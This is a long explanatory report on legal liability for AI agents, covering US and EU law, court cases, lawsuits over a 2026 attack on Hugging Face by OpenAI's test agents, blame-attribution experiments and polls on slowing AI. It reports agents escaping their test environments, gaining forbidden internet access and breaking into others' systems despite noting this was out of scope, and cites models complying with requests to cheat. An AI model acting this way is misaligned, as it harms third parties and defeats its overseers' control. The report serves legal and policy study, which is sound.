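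### California's ban on one defence, and the bills in Congress

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously but creates no new kind of liability. It applies to any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system alleged to have harmed the plaintiff. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, dispute causation, or say that someone else was more at fault, so the plaintiff has as much to prove as before.

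Srinivasan finds the law unclear when agents from several companies interact, because it does not specify which companies lose the defence. The natural reading is that all of them do, but that doesn't settle who pays. She thinks other doctrines would also be hard to apply. Product law has rules for the makers of components, but those rules are designed for components that somebody chose in advance, while one AI agent may select another during a task. Dividing fault among the companies would require a record of what each agent contributed, and most such systems don't keep one. She wants lawmakers to require these records.

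The bill in Congress closest to the events of July is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly causes" damage. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, so courts might have to decide whether a program can be reckless. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley avoids this problem by applying the word to people who design or deploy agents.

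On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the senators will have to reintroduce it.

Senator Josh Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, introduced with Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Its table of contents on congress.wiki lists separate sections on developers' liability, deployers' liability and "unconscionable" limits on liability. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties most need help because they have no contract with anyone involved.

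Senator Mark Warner introduced his AI AGENT Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* reports that his earlier draft would have barred an agent's provider from handing its authority to other agents without the user's specific consent, imposed duties that no contract could waive, and required real-time records. The records would supply some of the evidence that Srinivasan says is missing.

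### Contracts that push the risk onto customers

Some AI companies are using contracts to shift liability to their customers, even as legislators try to make the companies liable. Meta's terms for businesses, which took effect on 30 October 2026, make the customer entirely responsible for AI errors, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. A business can't negotiate these terms. If it disagrees, it has to stop using Meta's products commercially, which for many firms would mean giving up their Facebook page, advertising account and WhatsApp number.

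Under30CEO's *AI Liability*, relying on second-hand reports, adds that customers must indemnify Meta, or compensate it, for claims connected with its business agents, including legal fees. If a shop's Meta-built agent misleads a buyer who then sues Meta, the shop would have to pay Meta's costs, even if the fault lay in how Meta trained the model.

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) contained a similar clause, which made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, including activity by users of their own apps. In November 2026, OpenAI launched a service for businesses with terms that lawyers thought might waive claims unrelated to the service. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that OpenAI narrowed the waiver within hours of the outlet's first enquiry. The waiver now covers claims arising from the business's own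 AI agent, which are the claims a business would be most likely to need.

Anthropic's acceptable-use policy regulates how anyone uses its model. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) warns that a company with a customer-facing chatbot may therefore be in breach because of what its users do. The policy also requires human oversight of high-impact decisions about people. A deployer that ignored this requirement would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

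Like the contract in the invented case, these terms do not bind third parties, who can still sue the developer, the deployer or both. An indemnity from a five-person shop is worth no more than the shop can pay. Hyperdimensional points out that American courts once refused to enforce disclaimers like these for physical products, but software makers have mostly kept theirs.

Lawyers and technologists who write guides for businesses disagree about who should answer for an AI agent. Dickinson Wright stresses the responsibility of whoever uses the tool. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, want legal duties to follow whoever delegated authority to the system. Lior thinks the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. Mondaq asks which person or company was in the best position to prevent the harm. If a shop's purchasing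 agent broke into a supplier's database to check prices, the first two approaches would point to the shop and Lior's would point to the developer. Under Mondaq's approach, the answer would depend on whether the shop could have restricted the agent's access.

Artzt and deVadoss argue that human oversight counts only if the supervisor has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. Under that condition, a company could not shift its liability by hiring someone only to watch the system.

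### What courts have decided so far

Air Canada was the first well-known company to argue that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died, and it wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after travelling. In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument, found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is final, but the rulings of this small-claims tribunal do not bind other courts.

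*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a supplier can be liable alongside its customers. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In 2025 she let his age-discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated. The alleged agent is Workday the company, so the case does not establish that software can be a legal agent.

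In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son formed an attachment to a chatbot and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product-liability claims about the app's design to go forward, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character Technologies and Google, the other main defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the design was defective.

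*Benavides v. Tesla* is the only one of these cases in which a jury divided the fault. In 2019 a driver in Florida dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while Tesla's Autopilot was on. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla.

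Tesla still has to pay far more than those percentages suggest. The jury set compensation at $129 million, and Tesla's third is about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla owes alone because they punish a defendant for its own conduct. Tesla's total is about $243 million. The trial judge upheld the verdict in early 2026, leaving Tesla to appeal.

*Benavides* is the best guide to how a jury might treat a developer and a careless deployer. It suggests that a company can be liable for allowing foreseeable misuse of its product, even when the user was mostly at fault. The case applies less directly to an agent that escapes during a private test, because Tesla had sold the car and the victims had physical injuries, whereas such an agent has usually injured nobody physically and its developer may never have sold it.

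### The suits and inquiries over Hugging Face

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first suit over the Hugging Face attack. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 because Hugging Face had indicated that it would not take legal action. LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it. According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from accessing other people's computers without authorisation. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

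LASST must first show that it has standing to sue. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. The state's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation may qualify if it diverted staff time to deal with such a practice. OpenAI could also argue that AB 316's ban on blaming the AI does not apply. As Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes it, the law applies to AI alleged to have harmed "the plaintiff", and in this case the harm was to Hugging Face.

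A state, however, can sue under the same law without having suffered a loss, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI decided to test models in a flawed environment despite knowing the models were dangerous. The suit also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its controls and of creating a public nuisance, a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

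The fines would probably be small. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents the state cites as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. The court might count violations another way, such as by misleading statement or by victim. An order to change how it tests its models, or to give up profits, could cost OpenAI much more.

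CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major laboratory has identified. This is a weak defence to negligence, because a whole industry can be careless, but it supports the argument that no clear standard of care existed. The state also says OpenAI obstructed its investigation. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint describes the company's answers as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

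Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over harms from ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims of negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and misrepresentation. According to Dickinson Wright, the state now wants a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. If a judge granted the order, the liability suit would come close to halting OpenAI's development of new models.

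More than a dozen other state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to keep documents about the attack, Axios reports. One of them, Pennsylvania's, says in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but the model that did most of the damage was an internal one. The mistake could matter in court because product liability generally requires someone to have supplied the product.

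An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official on a congressional panel, expects the legal focus to be on the company's conduct rather than on the model.

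Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September and led a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. He argued that AI developers should face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that agents now do so much so fast that detailed human supervision is often impossible. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

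### Can a company hack somebody without meaning to?

Computer-crime laws are written for cases where a person decided to break in. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation, and lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000. California's equivalent applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed. The wording on causing access helps LASST, since OpenAI clearly caused the access in some sense, but it is harder to show that OpenAI did so knowingly.

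The warnings OpenAI's staff had in May and June are good evidence of carelessness, but they do not show that anyone at OpenAI knew the agents were entering Hugging Face's systems. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the person thought the fact highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Advising that a test could continue looks more like bad judgement than an attempt to avoid finding out.

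The agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, so a prosecutor might want to use their knowledge against OpenAI. If an agent is legally a tool, its written reasoning is just data that nobody had read. Treating it like an employee would attribute its knowledge to OpenAI, because a company usually counts as knowing what its employees learn at work. But OpenAI could reply that it isn't responsible for what an employee thinks while disobeying instructions.

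Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a way around this, proposed by the law professor Daniel Gervais and the Stanford fellow John Nay. They observe that courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds, and suggest doing something similar with AI agents without treating them as legal persons. A court would consider how far the system went beyond what people had directed, whether it kept pursuing its goal past obstacles, whether it invited people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was in use. The first two factors would count against the Hugging Face agents. No court has adopted the approach, and it would be risky in criminal cases, where a manager could go to prison for an intention that no human had. The panellists in Keith's report also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke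 the law.

The Hawley–Murphy bill would judge developers by whether they added reasonable safeguards, which avoids much of the puzzle of developers' liability. Murphy says it would make the heads of large AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". A jury would then have to decide what safeguards were reasonable. Negligence cases raise the same difficult question, but the penalty under the bill would be heavier.

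### Protection for researchers who speak up

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, protects employees of frontier developers who report danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

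An on-call OpenAI employee who had reported the message board in June 2026 would have had trouble meeting that standard, since nothing suggested 50 deaths. An older California law would have been more useful, because it protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer is breaking a law and tells the government or a person at work with authority over the matter. Neither law offers the same protection to an employee who goes straight to a newspaper. SB 53 would not cover the engineer in the invented case, because she works for a testing firm.

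The EU's general whistleblower directive protects employees and contractors who report breaches of the AI Act, and in some circumstances allows them to go public. But the Act excludes most research and testing before a product goes on the market, so an employee worried about a dangerous training run might have no breach to report. A better rule would protect anyone who reports a serious danger in good faith, even if no law forbids it.

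### How exposed testing firms are

An evaluator faces several of the same claims as a developer, often with less money to pay them. In the tests of Anthropic's models, a victim would have a plausible negligence claim against Irregular because it built the internet-connected environment. The victim could also sue Anthropic, because it told its models that they were offline without checking that this was true. A hacking charge against either company looks weak. Both apparently believed that the models had no internet access, so it would be hard to show that they knowingly broke into a computer.

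AISI did know about its connection, but letting an agent download tools is different from knowing that it will attack somebody. Because AISI is a government body, an American victim suing it in a US court would also have to overcome the law that shields foreign states from most lawsuits.

People who test models without the developer's permission face other risks. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to use the federal hacking law to charge good-faith security researchers who design their work to avoid harm. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. It would also do little to protect a researcher whose agent attacked a stranger's server, unless they had taken care to prevent that.

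### The Hugging Face break-in under these rules

The table applies the main rules to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so the questions in the table are about whether it is liable, not how to divide liability between a developer and a deployer.

| Claim | What helps the claimant | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Staff saw forbidden internet access in May and an alert in June, and the test later restarted | Whether Hugging Face could recover the cost of cleaning up, and what counted as reasonable isolation in 2026 |
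| American product liability | Some courts now allow design claims against AI products | Whether an unreleased model in its maker's own test is a product |
| EU product liability | Nothing, since the attack came before the directive applied and a company cannot claim | Little, for this incident |
| Liability for an agent's acts | The agents were working on a task that OpenAI had set | Whether rules about employees extend to software that disobeyed instructions |
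| Computer-crime law | OpenAI's agents caused the access, and its staff knew of earlier escapes | Whether that knowledge is enough to make the access "knowing" |
| Unfair competition and public nuisance | California needs no loss of its own, and says that OpenAI misled the public about its controls | Whether the conduct was unlawful or a nuisance, and how to count violations |

On the known facts, carelessness would be the easiest part of Hugging Face's case against OpenAI to prove. OpenAI's best arguments would concern the type of loss and the lack of an accepted standard for testing such models. Hugging Face could avoid the argument about loss by suing under California's hacking law, which lets a computer's owner recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered it. But it would then have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

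Hugging Face has the strongest claim for compensation but does not intend to pursue it, so a ruling is most likely to come from California's suit. The state's claims are about whether OpenAI's practices were unfair, misleading or a danger to the public, so even a clear victory might not establish whether the next victim can recover its losses. The two sides could also settle, as the parties did after Jesse Gelsinger's death and in *Garcia*, and then the court would not decide any of these questions.

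## How people assign blame, and what they say about stopping

In an American negligence trial, the jury usually divides the fault, as it did between Tesla and the driver in *Benavides*. Few AI cases have got that far, so researchers give volunteers short invented cases and ask how much each party is to blame. The answers show how people assign blame but don't establish that they are right to assign it that way, and some of the results suggest that they aren't.

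### When a driver and an automated car both fail

Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) ran five experiments about cars with two drivers, one to steer and the other to correct mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and in every case the car killed a pedestrian. In the first experiment, 786 American online workers used 100-point scales to rate how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

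When the first driver was on a safe course and the second wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, the second driver's ratings were about 64 points higher than the first's, whichever of them was the machine, with little difference between the two cases. When the first driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, both had made a mistake, and participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. In the second experiment, a machine driving alone scored 76, but a machine that made the same mistake with a human on watch scored 60. A human supervisor may therefore act as a moral crumple zone, reducing the blame on the manufacturer even if the supervisor prevents no crashes.

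The direction of this result has held up better than its size. In the fourth experiment, which used mock newspaper articles, the human's rating was about 11 points higher. The fifth used the same approach with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and the gap shrank to 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 4. The main change was the sample, so the larger gaps may partly reflect the kind of people who take paid online surveys. Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. A gap of under three points is weak support for such rules, though there may be good reasons for them.

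Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people consider what a driver is able to do when they assign blame. Their 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself for a long time, met something it could not handle and prompted the driver to take over at once. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, looking for a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming.

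Participants understood that distraction left the driver less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but they did not rate the distracted driver as less responsible. They rated the driver's responsibility more than 50 points higher than the car's or the manufacturer's, and they held daydreamers about as responsible as people who had chosen to read the news.

One can defend blaming a driver who reads the news, because the driver has chosen to become less able to react, much like someone who drinks before driving. This defence is weaker for daydreaming, which Beckers and colleagues note is common when people supervise a machine for a long time. A jury that ignored the driver's ability to react would be harsher than negligence law, which asks only for reasonable care.

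*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites other work, by Franklin and colleagues, in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. But in an agricultural example by Stuart and Kneer, a robot got less blame than a human or a company that made the same decision. Not all of these results conflict, because rating two partners who share a car is a different task from comparing a human's crash with a machine's. They do rule out any general claim that people blame machines less than humans.

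### Getting misconduct without asking for it

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied how people behave when a machine can cheat for them. In their first main study, 597 participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest person would earn about 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

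Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had a machine do it. Those who used the machine instructed it by either writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing a set of example reports to train it on, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95% |
| Explicit rules for the machine | about 75% |
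| A choice of training examples | about 50% |
| A goal set on a dial | about 15% |

More people arranged for cheating when they could describe it less precisely. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their rates of arranging for cheating were very similar to those in the first study. Köbis and colleagues favour the explanation that a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without having to think of themselves as liars. The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because participants' answers about their feelings showed no clear pattern.

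In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or an AI model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. When the instructions asked for complete dishonesty, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. Most of the humans refused, although refusing cost them money.

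The researchers then repeated this part with a task in which participants could under-report their earnings to avoid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing, which was still more than the humans did. The most effective remedy in both settings was to add an explicit ban on the specific kind of cheating to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty were less effective. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The temptation was also small, since participants could gain only a few cents by cheating.

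These experiments measured conduct rather than blame, but they are relevant to responsibility because someone who sets a dial to "maximize profit" can usually guess what will happen. A company that gives an agent a sales target and no limits is in a similar position. OpenAI, by contrast, did set limits, at least in its instructions for the ExploitGym test, which ruled out every approach but one.

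### The machine, its user and its developer

Observers seem lenient towards people who give vague instructions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American volunteers about an AI system that makes money by hacking bank accounts. The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself. Participants scored each party separately out of 100, so the scores need not add up to a fixed total.

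| What the user did | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| Told the AI to make money | 50 | 74 |
| Set no such goal; the AI decided to seek power and money | 49 | 73 |

Leaving the method to the AI cut the user's blame by 37 points. Together with the die-roll experiments, this suggests that a vague goal makes misconduct more likely and also protects the person who set it from blame. That inference may not fully hold, because the user in the hacking story seemed to mean no harm. Neither study measured how observers would judge someone who set the dial to profit expecting the machine to cheat.

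The last row is harder to justify. Participants blamed a user who had asked for nothing of the kind as much as one who had told the AI to make money. Perhaps they thought that anyone who uses a powerful AI accepts some of the risk, or they chose a number near the middle of the scale because they weren't sure.

People still expected more of humans than of machines. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack banks, participants rated the person's blame at about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice. This fits Awad and Levine's result for two drivers who both make mistakes.

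The fourth study added the developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. A malicious user then ordered the attack. Participants blamed the user most but thought the developer was better placed to foresee the harm. In the other version, the developer had skipped the tests, and the user asked only for money and left the AI unsupervised. Participants thought the developer had contributed about as much to the harm as the AI.

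Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user, especially in the second version, but hardly changed those for the AI. Participants apparently divided responsibility among the humans and judged the AI separately. They also saw no responsibility gap, since they readily held a company responsible for an attack that an AI had planned and carried out alone.

Participants judged the developer about as severely for skipping the tests as for ignoring their results, though the law is often harsher on a company that ignored a known danger. The two judgments aren't directly comparable, because the story in which the developer ignored its results also included a malicious user, who may have drawn some of the blame away from the developer.

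The fifth study gives the best reason to distrust these intuitions. It used the same story but described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this description lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28, even though the user's actions were the same. In a trial, the side that describes the system first might gain an advantage unrelated to fault.

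### What mock jurors do with the machine's share

A court cannot assign fault to an AI system because it is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues examined what happens to the blame that jurors would otherwise assign to the AI. They taught 199 American volunteers the basic legal tests for fault and gave each two of four cases: a kidnapping hoax with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted a business's data. The volunteers divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself.

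About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. They did so more often when the deployer had also contributed to the harm. Believing that everyday AI systems can plan or feel was at most weakly linked to blaming the AI, so these participants were not simply mistaking it for a person. One participant gave the AI 20% of the fault for leaking the manuscript, but added that teaching it to keep secrets was the deployer's job.

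The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who had given identical answers about the manuscript now disagreed:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
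| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, as a court would move a careless employee's share to the employer. Participant B increased everyone's share in proportion. Participant C increased the victim's and the user's shares, and even reduced the deployer's.

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved some of the AI's share of the blame to the victim or the user. Most of these went no further than participant B's answer. That approach is defensible because American courts often divide a bankrupt defendant's share in the same way. About 27% of the answers went further, as participant C's did.

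This can cost victims a lot of money. If the loss is $100,000, the victim could recover up to $90,000 under participant A's figures and $75,000 under participant C's. If the user is bankrupt and each party pays only its own share, those amounts fall to $55,000 and $30,000. In the few states where any fault by the victim bars the claim, even the 10% that A assigned to the victim would leave them with nothing.

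Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. On C's figures, the victim could then collect the full $75,000 from the deployer even if the user were bankrupt, but would still lose $15,000 because C moved fault onto the victim. To prevent that loss, a judge could tell jurors to count the AI's conduct as the deployer's own.

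Jurors' rankings also seem more reliable than their percentages. When participants thought one party had more duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But when they thought two parties were alike in these respects, they gave them shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time. This inconsistency matters in states where a party's liability changes sharply at 50% or 51%.

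In the last stage, participants learned of such thresholds and saw what their percentages would mean in dollars. Few changed an answer enough to cross a threshold, and those who did gave other reasons for the change. Real juries may respond more, because they have an injured person in front of them. Best and Donohue, whom the paper cites, found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where doing so would bar compensation. Their evidence is observational, so other differences between the states could explain this result.

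### What polls say about slowing down

In American polls, far more people want AI development to slow down than speed up, but few want to stop it altogether. In the newest poll, by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 8 October 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

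That question is about speed, and someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to slow it down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll that comes closer to a policy choice. The 2,051 adults polled on 16–18 September tended to say that development should slow down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

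People who fear catastrophe don't necessarily support a ban. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from about the same time in which 33% saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. Some of those people must want to slow AI down rather than stop it, unless the two polls had very different samples.

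Support for caution looks even higher when a poll offers only two options and no middle answer. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Support for caution in AP-NORC's poll would also have reached 80% if about 60% of the people who said the speed was "about right" had chosen the careful option instead.

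Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports a 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The 2026 figure of 64% came from a different question, so the lower number doesn't show that people have become more relaxed. Fox found that the share of voters who were very or extremely worried about AI rose by seven points in the two years to December 2025.

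Far more people support stopping AI development until it is proven safe than support stopping it completely. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, about 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and its figure combines people who would allow development once that condition is met with people who would never allow it. The question covered only superhuman AI, so someone could agree with it and still want better versions of today's products.

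| Poll | Sample and date | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | US adults, published October 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| CBS News and YouGov | 2,051 US adults, September 2026 | Includes slowing down and stopping completely | Most common view: slow down; very few would stop |
| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development or rapid progress | About 80%, 20% |
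| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI not until proven safe, or never | About 64% for the two combined |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | 1,001 Americans, 2023 | Slow down or speed up | 72%, 8% |

AI researchers were much more divided, at least in 2023. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them that autumn for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). When asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster. The survey took place long before agents began breaking into other companies' computers, so researchers may well answer differently now.

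### What respondents would give up

Poll respondents can say they want AI development to slow down without having to give anything up. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But respondents rated each aim separately and could call all of them important. In the CBS poll, many people must have wanted both to slow down and to stay ahead of China, though slowing down could mean losing that lead.

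Fox asked voters to choose between caution and competition, and they chose caution by a wide margin. But the question presented caution as a way to manage risk and didn't mention anything voters might lose. A harder question would be whether people would accept a one-year delay if it meant waiting a year longer for new medical treatments or letting a Chinese company release the next leading model first. Pollsters would also have to specify the length of the delay, since "slow down" could mean Anthropic's 14-day wait or a ten-year halt.

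Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox poll, 28% would leave oversight to the technology industry, 26% to state governments, 24% to Congress and 11% to the president. In the 2023 survey, 82% did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. The industry could still come first in the Fox poll with 28% because the poll split government into three options, which together drew 61%.
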